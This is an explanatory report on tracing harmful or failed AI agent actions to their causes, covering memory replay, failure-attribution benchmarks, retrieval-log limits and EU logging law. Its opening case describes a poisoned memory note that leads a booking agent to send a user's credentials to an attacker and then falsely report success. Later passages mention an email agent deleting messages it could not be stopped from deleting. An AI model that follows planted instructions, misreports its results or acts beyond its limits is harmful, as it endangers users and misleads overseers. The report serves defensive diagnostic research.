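An engineer investigating a harmful action has to narrow a provenance graph down to the items that made a difference. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that books flights. Before it searches for a flight and pays, the agent retrieves five memories. One is harmless but looks suspicious because it has unusual wording and scores highly on relevance and on the model's attention. Another looks like a routine note about payment but contains an address that an attacker controls. The agent sends the user's credentials to that address and reports a successful booking.

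Only neutralising the routine-looking note stops the leak. To find this out, an investigator has to rerun the agent for each memory, which is slow and needs a working copy of everything the agent was using. Reading the record of the original run takes less work, so an investigator would normally start there.

### Reading the transcript

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can find the fault in a transcript. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, where one agent might plan the work while others browse the web or open files. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 runs, and the other 58 came from one hand-built team.

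Three experts labelled each run with the agent responsible for the failure and the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole run at once. The best score for the exact step was 14.2%, from a different method that showed the model one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake. Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the models were barely better than chance at finding the step. On the longest runs, of about 90 to 130 steps, every method's step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

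Scores on the same benchmark rose substantially in 2026. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a method called EMFA around GPT-4o. It maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, selects up to four candidate steps, and asks the model whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to identify the failing step.

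| Reader of the transcript | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole run at once (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
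| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

The two 2025 rows show tests in which GPT-4o was not given the right answer to the task. The percentages for the three newest models are consistent with test sets of only 28 and 63 runs, so one run can shift a score by up to 3.6 points and the ranking of these models means little. Still, all three matched or came close to a specialised method on an older model.

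*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reduced the amount of text the model has to read. Its program starts from the final result and works backwards through the points where one agent handed work to another or where the same number or name reappears. It then gives the model those steps in detail, with an outline of the rest. In four settings, this method was 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points more accurate than the best of ten rival methods and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

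Runs by a single agent are easier to diagnose. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves them out of its tests on a larger successor to Who&When because performance on them is "nearly saturated". In a team, which agent to blame can depend on a convention. Suppose a planning agent gives a bad instruction and a browsing agent follows it, although it could have noticed the mistake. Correcting either agent's mistake would have saved the task. Liao and colleagues decide such cases by fixed rules, which, for example, distinguish the agent that wrote a plan from the agent that carried it out.

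Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of seven small open models as the models read the transcripts. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe found the failing step in 47.6% of the generated teams' runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. However, the comparison favours the probe because, unlike the prompted model, it had learned where the experts tend to place the error by training on labelled examples.

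The position of the labels can inflate scores in other ways too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) scored rules that ignore a run's content. Always naming the last step is right for about 12% of the hand-built team's runs, better than any of the 2025 methods in the table. Always naming the first step is right for 16% of the other runs. The 2026 scores are well above both, so the newer models must be using some information from the text.

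These scores still measure agreement with experts, who imagined the corrected run but did not carry it out. In the booking case, a reader could notice that the address in the payment note also appears in the payment request. This is good evidence, but someone has to run the agent without the note to find out whether it would have used the same address anyway.

### Replaying the booking

Pan and colleagues replay a run as follows:

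1. Restore the state just before the action, including the agent's history, its tools and their data.
2. Let the agent continue to the end with all its memories unchanged.
3. Return to the same starting state and neutralise one memory. A language model rewrites it to remove the suspected harmful instruction and keep the harmless facts. The other memories stay as they were.
4. Let the agent continue to the end again, with the same settings and the same seed for its random choices.
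5. Compare the two branches, then repeat the procedure for the next memory.

The comparison produces four yes-or-no answers. One records whether the agent's next action changed, which includes a different tool, different details (such as the destination of a payment) or a different order of calls. The others record whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a broken rule was no longer broken, and whether a failed task now succeeded. For the attack,

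y = 1 if the attack succeeds in the original branch and fails in the neutralised one, and y = 0 otherwise.

The answers about attacks, rules and tasks are "yes" only for a change in one direction. If neutralising a memory *introduces* an attack, that is not evidence that the memory was causing one. The answer about the next action is "yes" for any change, even if the agent merely found another reasonable way to do the job.

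Comparing both the action and the outcome with those of the original run helps to interpret a rerun. If the action changes but the credentials still leak, the memory affected the agent's plan but was not necessary for the leak.

Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, Pan and colleagues repeat each pair R times and take a majority vote on each of the four questions. They use R = 3. If a single pair gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong in

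3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of cases. The vote can also hide a real but occasional effect. Suppose a note causes a leak in 30% of pairs. At least two of three pairs will show it only 21.6% of the time, so the vote will usually clear a note that is far too dangerous to keep. An investigator should therefore save the individual results as well as the vote. It would also help to replay the unchanged branch against itself with different seeds, to see how often the action changes when nobody has altered anything.

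For K memories, one round of replay needs K neutralised branches and one original branch that they all share. With R rounds, the number of continuations is

R × (K + 1).

Testing five memories in three rounds takes 18 continuations for a single action. If an agent took 20 actions with five memories in view each time, an engineer who didn't know which action to examine would need up to 360. Continuations from later actions would be short, but each one may include many calls to the model and its tools. An engineer can do this after a serious incident, but a booking service can't do it before every payment.

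### A predictor trained on replays

Pan and colleagues therefore do the replays in advance and use the results to train a fast predictor. They start with a language model of 7 billion weights and replace the part that writes text with four outputs, one for each of the questions above. The predictor takes as input the task, the agent's history, the memory being examined and the other retrieved memories. Its input excludes the agent's planned action and anything that happens later, so it can run before the agent acts. A memory's risk is the highest of its four predicted probabilities.

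The researchers tested the predictor on agents that use medical records, agents that plan driving routes, and a mixed set of agents and attacks. They compared it with prompted models that received the same information. *Average precision* measures how well a method ranks the influential memories above the others. A random order scores roughly the share of memories that are influential. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

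| | Medical records | Driving | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, random order | 0.064 | 0.106 | 0.041 |
| Average precision, Claude Opus 5 with examples | 0.369 | 0.477 | 0.130 |
| Average precision, DriftGuard | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.242 |
| Influential memories found by Claude Opus 5, with 10% false alarms | 53.2% | 56.2% | 39.8% |
| Influential memories found by DriftGuard, with 10% false alarms | 66.8% | 72.6% | 55.2% |

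A small model trained on replays was better at this task than a much stronger model that read the same text. It still missed 27% to 45% of the influential memories when set to wrongly flag one harmless memory in ten. On the mixed set, about 41 of every 1,000 memories are influential. The small model would flag 23 of these and 96 harmless ones, so about one flag in five would be correct.

The prediction depends heavily on the history before the action. Average precision on the driving set fell from 0.614 to 0.475 when the researchers removed the history, and to 0.385 when they shuffled it. A filter that uses only the note would lack this history.

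The system worked better as a defence than these scores suggest. It rewrote every memory above a risk threshold before the agent acted. Across three kinds of attack on three benchmarks, the share of successful attacks fell from 20–77% to 3–6%, and the agents completed more of their tasks. The thresholds were low, at predicted risks of 3.3% to 9.3%, so the system could rewrite a memory on weak evidence. It added 1.5 seconds per task on average, and direct replay took about 20 times as long.

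A high risk score is a reason for an investigator to test a memory. It means that similar memories have changed what agents did in similar situations, but the engineer would still need to replay this booking to find out whether the payment note caused this leak. Pan and colleagues also warn that the defence may not work against new kinds of attack or in new settings.

### Errors made before retrieval

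Neutralising an agent's memories can reveal the effect of a note that was in its context, but the fault may be a missing note. If a summary omits "peanut oil" from the user's message about a nut allergy, rewriting the remaining entries won't show where that detail was lost.

In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trace such errors through the whole life of a memory. They add code to a memory system to record each operation, such as extracting a fact, updating an entry, retrieving it or writing an answer. The record is a provenance graph that links every operation to its input and output texts, so it shows which operation produced each text.

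A language model then searches the graph for the earliest faulty operation. It starts from the question and the old messages that best match both the question and its correct answer. It examines the operations that used the earliest of these texts, judges whether each worked correctly, and follows the information forward if it did. In the allergy example, it might find the peanut oil in the user's message and the summariser's input, but not in the summary. The summariser would then be at fault, even if retrieval and the booking came months later.

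The researchers ran four memory systems on public test conversations, collected 1,514 errors and had people label 160 failures. The table shows how well GPT-5.4 diagnosed these 160 failures and the average cost per diagnosis.

| Method | Type of error correct | Faulty operation correct | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 51.9% | 18.8% | 1.17 million | 0.9 |
| Follow the graph | 54.4% | 38.1% | 1.88 million | 4.1 |
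| Search the operations by keyword | 53.8% | 46.3% | 0.30 million | 1.0 |

Both methods that used the recorded operations were at least twice as good at finding the faulty operation as reading the log. Keyword search, which ignores the links between operations, did best overall and cost least. Following the links did better for Mem0, a system whose errors often arise when it writes or updates a memory. The model using keyword search tended to jump straight to the end of the process, near the answer. For EverMemOS, following the links found only 7.5% of the faulty operations, compared with 35% for keyword search.

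Deng and colleagues define a faulty operation by a counterfactual, but they do not rerun the agent to test it. One reason is that they would have to rerun everything that came after an early error. Another is that a later step may fail even after the earlier one is corrected, which would make the correction look useless. They instead ask whether the answer would have been right if the operation *and every later one* had worked properly. This is a sensible way to assign fault, but the result is a judgement about an ideal system, and the real one might still have failed with that operation corrected. The method also requires the correct answer, which is easy to supply in a test but can be hard to supply for a real complaint.

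An imperfect diagnosis can still help repair a system. The researchers used MemTrace to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and Mem0's score on a test of long conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting the prompts without the diagnosis lowered the score to 44.7%. Errors in individual diagnoses matter less here because a developer can act on patterns across many failures. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that methods that were often wrong about single runs still identified the agent that failed most often. But a customer who wants to know why one payment went astray can't rely on such patterns.

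### Actions that were not failures

The methods above all start from a failure. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer asks for an update on a late parcel and the agent issues a full refund. The customer is happy and no tool reports an error, but the company may well want to know why the agent gave the refund. The agent's memory contains a record of high ratings after earlier refunds.

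The researchers call their approach *agentic attribution*. It treats the run as a sequence of components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is a user message, a retrieved memory, a tool result or a piece of the agent's own reasoning. It keeps the action a fixed and reveals the components to the model one at a time. The gain from component i is

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the action. If the probability of a refund were 2% before the memory appeared and 40% after it, the memory's gain would be log(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0.

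Within the components that have large gains, the method scores each sentence s in two ways. *Drop* is the fall in log-probability when s is removed, and *hold* compares s alone with the full context up to that point. When the two are added, the terms for the full context cancel and leave

score(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | everything except s).

This helps with redundant evidence, because a sentence that leave-one-out would miss can still score well by itself.

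Qian and colleagues built eight cases with Llama 3.1 70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop and benefited from it. The top sentence was about the $800 the laptop had helped the user earn. The assistant had apparently generalised from one lucky purchase.

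Five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely driven each action, and the researchers kept those that all five chose. The method's top sentence was among them in 93.75% of the components tested, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. This is a good result, but it comes from very few cases and is again measured against human judgement. People may agree on the most sensible reason for an action when the model was responding to something else.

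The method doesn't rerun any tools, so it would work on a payment that nobody can repeat. But it needs the model's probabilities and measures only how likely the *recorded* action was. It can't show what the agent would have done without the memory, or whether the outcome would have been better. The order of the components also affects the gains. If the agent writes "I will issue a refund" just before doing so, that sentence may make the refund almost certain and receive a large gain, even though the memory prompted the refund.

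### Whether the situation can be restored

Replay shows what the agent would otherwise have done only if both runs start from the same situation. The mathematical argument in Pan and colleagues' paper relies on the assumption that they can. Researchers can easily arrange this in a benchmark because they control the tools, but a real airline will have sold seats and changed prices since the booking. Some actions also shouldn't be repeated for a test, such as sending the credentials.

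An engineer could replace the airline's site with a program that returns the recorded results. This works until the neutralised branch requests something the original agent never did, such as a payment page. The recording contains no response to that request, so the engineer has to make one up, and the outcome may depend on what the engineer chooses.

Simulating the user causes similar problems. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer, and tried to detect failed runs from the wording of the conversation. Their detector scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, when an open model did. The choice of model for the customer evidently changes the conversations, so replaying a long exchange may partly test the simulated user.

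### Whether the replacement is neutral

A replacement text should omit the suspected cause and leave everything else unchanged. Pan and colleagues use a language model to write the replacement, and discard pairs in which the rewrite keeps the suspect content or damages the useful part.

This version of replay still depends on judging memories by their appearance, which replay is meant to avoid. The model that writes the replacement has to recognise what is suspect in the original, and the payment note was dangerous because it looked routine. If the model leaves the attacker's address in place, both branches will leak the credentials and the note will appear harmless. If the researchers notice and discard the pair, they lose an example of the kind they most need.

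The rewriter can also remove too much. When the researchers set the risk threshold near zero, so that the system rewrote almost every memory, the agents' success at their ordinary tasks collapsed. An agent may therefore act differently after a rewrite because it lost something useful, such as the traveller's preferred airport. To check this, an engineer could write the replacement by hand and change only one detail. In the booking case, the engineer would put the airline's real payment address into the note.

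### Whether there is one cause

Pan and colleagues neutralise one memory at a time and acknowledge that this misses interactions between memories. If two notes contained the attacker's address, each would seem to have no effect, like the two allergy notes in the earlier example. Testing every combination of five memories takes 31 neutralised branches per round instead of five.

A quicker check is to neutralise all five together. If this stops the leak when no single change did, at least two memories are involved, and the engineer can start testing pairs. If the leak continues, the cause is probably outside the retrieved memories, perhaps in a standing instruction or a tool result.

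The trained predictor may be less vulnerable to this problem than the replays it was trained on, because it scores each memory using what it has learned from other cases. In one defence test, the attack's success rate on one benchmark fell from 46.7% to 5.3%, even though the attack altered three memories per task.

Some failures have no decisive step to find. Naagarajan and Streif used a simulated airline and a simulated shop, where they could check after each of the agent's changes to the database whether the customer's goal was still achievable. A change made the goal unachievable in only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible. The share of failed runs with such a change ranged from 2.3% in the shop to 36.4% at the airline for the same model, and it reached 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telephone-support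 tasks.

When an agent gives up, the convention is to label the point where it stopped. A rule that always picks the last step, regardless of what happened in the run, was right for 96% of one set of failures in the shop. This rule shows when the agent failed but not why. To find the reason, an engineer would have to replay the run with something *added*, such as a clearer instruction or a missing fact, and see whether the agent continues.

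## What a retrieval log can and cannot show

When only a *retrieval log* remains, an engineer can't replay an agent's actions. The log lists which memories the system retrieved in each episode (one request and the agent's response) and whether the agent succeeded. The engineer can compare the requests the agent handled with the allergy line in view to those it handled without it. This comparison may not show how much the line helped, even though a long log resembles a large set of experiments.

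Many systems retrieve a fixed number of memories, the k that best match the request. Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that if every episode retrieves exactly k memories, the log does not determine the value of any memory, however many episodes it contains.

"Value" here means a memory's Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to expected success across all the orders in which the memories could be added. If memories don't affect one another's usefulness, a memory's Shapley value is the amount it adds on its own.

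### Four memories and six episodes

Behnam's example has four memories, A to D, and an agent that retrieves two at a time. The log contains each of the six possible pairs once. If the memories don't interact,

expected score = baseline + the values of the retrieved memories,

where the baseline is the score with no memories at all. There are five unknown numbers (the baseline and four values) and six results, so the log seems long enough.

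The table fills in the example with invented scores between 0 and 1. The first column is one possible set of values. The second adds s = 0.1 to every value and subtracts 2s = 0.2 from the baseline, and the third does the same with s = −0.1.

| | First version | s = 0.1 | s = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value of B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value of C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
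| Value of D | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Score with A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score with A and C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score with A and D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with B and D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score with C and D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score with A alone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Score with B, C and D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Each pair's predicted score is the same in all three versions, because the 2s it gains from its two memories cancels the 2s it loses from the baseline. Yet D is useless in the first version, helpful in the second and harmful in the third. Retrieving the same pairs a thousand times would give more precise estimates of the six scores, but all three versions would still fit them.

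The last two rows add two hypothetical episodes to the log, one with a single memory and one with three. The score with A alone changes by s − 2s = −s, and the score with B, C and D changes by 3s − 2s = s. If the agent scores 0.5 both times, only the first version fits. Either episode would be enough if scores were exact, but real outcomes are noisy, so an engineer would need many such episodes.

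The six pairs do determine the *differences* between values. Comparing the score for A and C with the score for B and C shows that A is worth 0.1 more than B in every version. An engineer can therefore use the log to rank the four memories correctly, but it gives no zero point, so the engineer can't tell which are worth keeping.

### Why a longer log does not help

The proof also covers memories that interact. Let v(S) be the agent's expected success with the set of memories S, including any joint effects. Now consider a second agent with

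v′(S) = v(S) + s(|S| − k),

where |S| is the number of memories in S. For any set of exactly k memories, the added term is zero, so the two agents produce the same log. But each additional memory is worth s more to the second agent than to the first, so all its Shapley values are higher by s. As long as success is never certain or impossible, a small enough s always gives a valid second agent. No statistical method can then close in on the right value as the log grows, because two different right values produce the same data.

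Varying the number of retrieved memories removes this ambiguity, but other retrieval practices cause similar ones, such as giving each question memories that no other question uses. If a question has ten such memories and the agent answers it once, that result can determine at most one of the ten values, however many memories are retrieved.

A retrieval log also cannot separate the effects of two memories that always appear together. If the system retrieves "allergic to nuts" and "prefers fish restaurants" for exactly the same requests, raising one memory's value and lowering the other's by the same amount would not change any prediction. At best, the log determines the sum of the two values. A profile inserted whole into every conversation, as ChatGPT's appeared to be in 2025, is an extreme case because all its lines appear in the same conversations.

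Retrieving three memories on some occasions and five on others may not be enough either. If the system always takes them from the top of the same ranking, the first three appear every time, and the fourth and fifth always appear together.

### Fourteen benchmarks

An engineer can check for all these problems without knowing whether any episode succeeded. If memories don't interact, the engineer needs only the number of episodes, how often the system retrieved each memory, and how often it retrieved each pair together. A value that fails this check also fails if memories do interact, because interactions add unknowns but no data.

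Behnam applied the check to fourteen benchmarks of memory and retrieval, at several retrieval sizes each, for 55 configurations in all. None of the configurations determined the value of any memory. Within each context, every episode retrieved the same number of memories, and that alone is enough to explain the result. Twelve of the benchmarks also gave each question, document or conversation its own store. In HotpotQA, where each question comes with about ten paragraphs, 300 questions had a total of 2,971 memories. Even with varied retrieval sizes, asking each question once could have determined at most 300 of those values.

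The result follows from how the benchmarks are set up, so it doesn't show how many deployed systems have the same problem. The number of memories used will vary in an assistant that chooses when to open memory files, as with Anthropic's memory tool, and in a system that inserts every memory above a similarity threshold. It might be possible to determine some values from these systems' logs, but someone would have to check.

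### Retrieving differently to learn more

Behnam's method, LEDGER, starts with this check. It estimates the values that the log determines, gives each a confidence interval, and reports the rest as undetermined. Standard statistical software would return a number for every memory without showing which numbers came from the data and which came from the software's rule for choosing among equally good answers. LEDGER also merges memories with identical histories into one unit, since the log might determine their total.

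LEDGER changes what the agent retrieves to make future logs more informative. It puts all memories in one shared store and randomly chooses whether to retrieve three, five or eight of them. It fills about 40% of these slots with the least-retrieved of the 20 memories most similar to the question, and the rest with the most similar ones. As the retrieval counts change, the same question brings up different sets of memories.

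Behnam tested this on HotpotQA by pooling the paragraphs from 300 questions into one store and asking each question 24 times. Ordinary retrieval always took the top of a fixed ranking, so it determined only 0.1% of the values, even though its size also varied. LEDGER's retrieval determined 79.7%. In a smaller test with 100 questions, merging raised the share from 81.5% to 99.2%, with each merged group counted as one unit.

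The change lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.2. Behnam had predicted almost no loss of accuracy, and withdrew that claim. On LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The difference probably depends on how well ordinary retrieval already works. It found 93% of the relevant evidence on HotpotQA, so unfamiliar memories often displaced useful ones. On LoCoMo it found only 24%, so there was less useful evidence to displace.

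The gain in determined values on HotpotQA does not fully generalize. On two LoCoMo conversations, LEDGER's retrieval raised the share only from 0.193 to 0.321. In a separate test on three of the audited benchmarks, the remedy determined 46%, 13% and 8% of the values, each below the minimum Behnam had set for it in advance. Few real users will ask the same question 24 times, although an assistant may receive many similar requests. Pooling also lowered accuracy on LongMemEval, another test of long conversations, from 41.7% with separate stores to 26.0% with a shared one.

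### What a determined value means

Even a value that the log determines may not measure a memory's effect, because retrieval depends on the request. If a note about a favourite café comes up only when the user wants something simple, the agent will usually succeed with the note in view, and the note's estimated value may reflect how easy the request was. Behnam acknowledges that values estimated from real logs describe an association between retrieval and success. They can be interpreted causally if retrieval doesn't depend on the request, but a useful assistant has to choose which memories to retrieve according to the request.

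The values are also averages over many requests, so they do not show what caused a single action. If an agent sent a user's credentials to an attacker, a note that is useful on average could still have caused it. The values depend on how success is defined, too. In the flight-booking attack described earlier, the agent reported a successful booking, so a log that relied on this report would count the booking as a success for the malicious payment note.

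Like a provenance graph, a complete retrieval log can rule out memories the system never retrieved, but it does not show which of the retrieved memories determined its decision. This limit applies even to logs that the law requires.

### Systems that rank memories by a learned score

Some agents already use their history to decide which memories to retrieve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, attach a score to each stored experience and update it after every task in which the agent used that experience:

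new score = old score + α(r − old score),

where r is the result of the task and α sets the speed of learning. Every memory in the context receives the same r. In the four-memory example, the scores would settle around the average result of the episodes in which each memory appeared, which is 0.57 for A, 0.50 for B and C, and 0.43 for D. These scores are the same in all three versions of the table. A system that deleted every memory scoring below 0.45 would delete D whether it was harmful, useless or helpful.

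The scores predict success, but this is weak evidence that they measure how much a memory contributes. Zhang and colleagues grouped tasks by the scores of their memories and found that the success rate rose from 21.5% in the lowest group to 88.1% in the highest, a correlation of 0.861. *MemQ* (2026), which describes a related system, reports a correlation of 0.640 over 480 runs. But a memory retrieved mainly in easy tasks would also have a high score and precede many successes, even if it contributed nothing.

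A score can still be useful for retrieval. With MemRL, agents solved an average of 79.8% of tasks at least once over ten rounds, compared with 76.0% for the best rival memory system. Zhang and colleagues recognise that credit is ambiguous when an agent uses several memories at once, and suggest Shapley methods as future work. Those methods would face the same ambiguity if they used only a log with a fixed retrieval size.

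Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call one result of shared credit the *memory-reward trap*. A useless memory gains a good score because the system retrieves it alongside useful ones, and the good score then leads to more retrievals. They show that when the score is an average of n results, its expected squared error as a measure of contribution is

(b + a)² + σ²/n.

Here b is the success rate without the memory, a is the bias from the other memories retrieved with it and the tasks it appears in, and σ² is the variance of the results. More data shrinks only the second term.

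The researchers tested the trap by making 10% of an agent's initial memories useless noise. Over ten rounds under MemRL, a noisy memory's score went up 3.7 times on average. When they encouraged the agent to try neglected memories more often, the figure rose to 7.2 and the success rate fell from 79.2% to 78.4%. Their own system, which keeps at most four scored memories per task and replaces them as new experience arrives, reduced the figure to 2.4 and reached a success rate of 82.0%. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve credit assignment, because it too learns only from the results of whole tasks.

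Some scores come from sources other than this kind of log. *MemLens* (2026) describes a system that estimates each memory's usefulness with a small stand-in model and ratings from a language model, then keeps the memories that score well. Its scores depend on how closely the stand-in resembles the real agent. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) combines a procedure's reliability with how often and how recently the agent used it, using hand-set weights. However, a memory can come up often without helping much. During training, developers can use replay so that they don't rely on the log alone. The method in *Memory-R2* (2026) restarts the agent several times from the same memory state, so that differences in earlier memories don't distort the comparison between runs.

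Identifying the undetermined values is not yet enough to decide which memories to delete. In a simulation with 40 memories, LEDGER reported estimates for 31, and these followed the true values more closely than simple averages of past results did (rank correlation 0.892 versus 0.724). Behnam then kept only 30% of the memories, ranking the undetermined ones last. The agent succeeded in an average of 5.5 of 300 episodes, compared with 7.1 when Behnam used the simple averages to choose which memories to keep. Even using the true Shapley values gave only 6.5. These success rates are too low to settle much, and Behnam did not complete a planned test on real data. Still, it seems to be a mistake to treat undetermined memories as worthless.

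### Giving memories a random chance

A memory that the system never retrieves has no record of success or failure. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) found that this was true of 54% of the memories needed to answer questions in LongMemEval and 67% in LoCoMo. Adding such a memory to the store or removing it doesn't show whether it is useful, because the agent sees the same context either way and the measured effect is zero, as it would be for a useless memory. The system could find more of the needed memories by retrieving more, but it would have to retrieve much of the store. In the memory program mem0, it would have had to retrieve 138 memories, from stores that held 291 on average, to find half of the needed ones it had missed.

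Their solution is to intervene in retrieval. The system reserves some of the places in the context for memories chosen at random, with each memory getting nearly the same number of turns. With 90 episodes, two reserved places and 32 memories, each memory appears five or six times. The estimate of its value is

average result when chosen − average result when not chosen.

This avoids both problems with ordinary logs. Chance decides when the memory appears, not the request, so easy tasks don't systematically favour it. The estimate also compares the memory with whatever else would have filled its place, a difference an engineer can measure even when the number of memories retrieved is fixed. To learn what a memory adds compared with an *empty* place, the engineer would also have to vary the number retrieved, or replay the episode without it.

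On LongMemEval, random places raised the AUROC for telling needed memories from unneeded ones from 0.54, close to chance, to 0.66. When the system used the estimates to free space, it deleted 5.2 needed memories for every 100 places it freed, compared with 10.9 when the randomisation applied only to the store. The improvement is modest, and in the meantime users receive some answers based on randomly chosen memories. Simple rules, such as keeping recent or frequently used memories, were much less likely to select a needed memory for deletion.

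Even with better estimates, a memory's usefulness depends on the question. On LoCoMo, values estimated for a particular question separated needed from unneeded memories with a score of 0.78, but a single value per memory, averaged over questions, scored only 0.58. Most needed memories mattered for just one question in thirty. Behnam and Wang tried several ways of combining a memory's values into one number, but none of the resulting numbers had a correlation above 0.10 with what the memory contributed to new questions.

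Suppose one request in thirty involves food, and the profile line about the nut allergy raises the chance of a safe answer to those requests by 60 percentage points. Averaged over all requests, it raises that chance by two points. A system that deletes memories with low average values might remove the line before the next restaurant booking, even if it measured the average perfectly.

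## What the law requires to be recorded

Two European laws depend on someone being able to reconstruct what an automated system did. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain AI systems to keep logs. The GDPR, the data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Neither law has specific rules for an agent's memory, so how far these duties extend to it is open to interpretation.

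The logging duties cover only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and evaluating students. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component of regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that books restaurants or an agent that tidies an inbox would normally fall outside both, so the Act would not require these logs for most of the systems in the earlier cases.

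A recruitment agent with a memory would be covered. Suppose on 10 March 2028 an applicant tells such an agent that she can't start a job before September, and it writes "limited availability" in her file. In December she applies for a different post, which she could start at once. The agent retrieves the old note and rejects her, and no person reviews the rejection.

### Logs, retention and oversight

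Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider needs in order to monitor the system after release. They must also help the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation. The Act largely leaves providers to work out which events those are.

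Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs for these systems must record when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The database is the closest thing in Article 12 to a memory store. The log must identify it, but the article does not expressly require a copy of what it contained when the system checked it.

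Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Several companies may control different parts of the evidence. The employer might hold the applicant's file while the software's provider holds the retrieval records and a third company runs the model. Article 25 requires the software's provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. If the Act doesn't require the provider to log hidden instructions or an encrypted summary, the agreement may not have to cover them either.

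Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Summer Yue could not stop her email agent from her phone when it began deleting messages. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who sees only the applicant's low ranking could override it, but would have little reason to unless they knew it came from a nine-month-old note.

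### When the duties begin

None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The original start date for systems listed in Annex III was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged. The European Commission can limit some of the duties, including logging, for AI in products covered by other rules that protect people at least as well.

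Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This test could give odd results for a system with a memory. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could collect notes for years and come to rank applicants quite differently, even though its code and weights stayed the same. On a plain reading, its design would not have changed, so it would stay exempt.

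The regulation mentions agents in only one place, a list of codes for the kinds of AI that an assessment body is competent to examine. The list includes "agentic AI" among emerging technologies. The regulation has no logging rule specific to agents.

### The right to an explanation

The GDPR applies to the recruitment agent regardless of its release date. Article 22 covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the person affected to meaningful information about the logic involved.

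The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the judgment.

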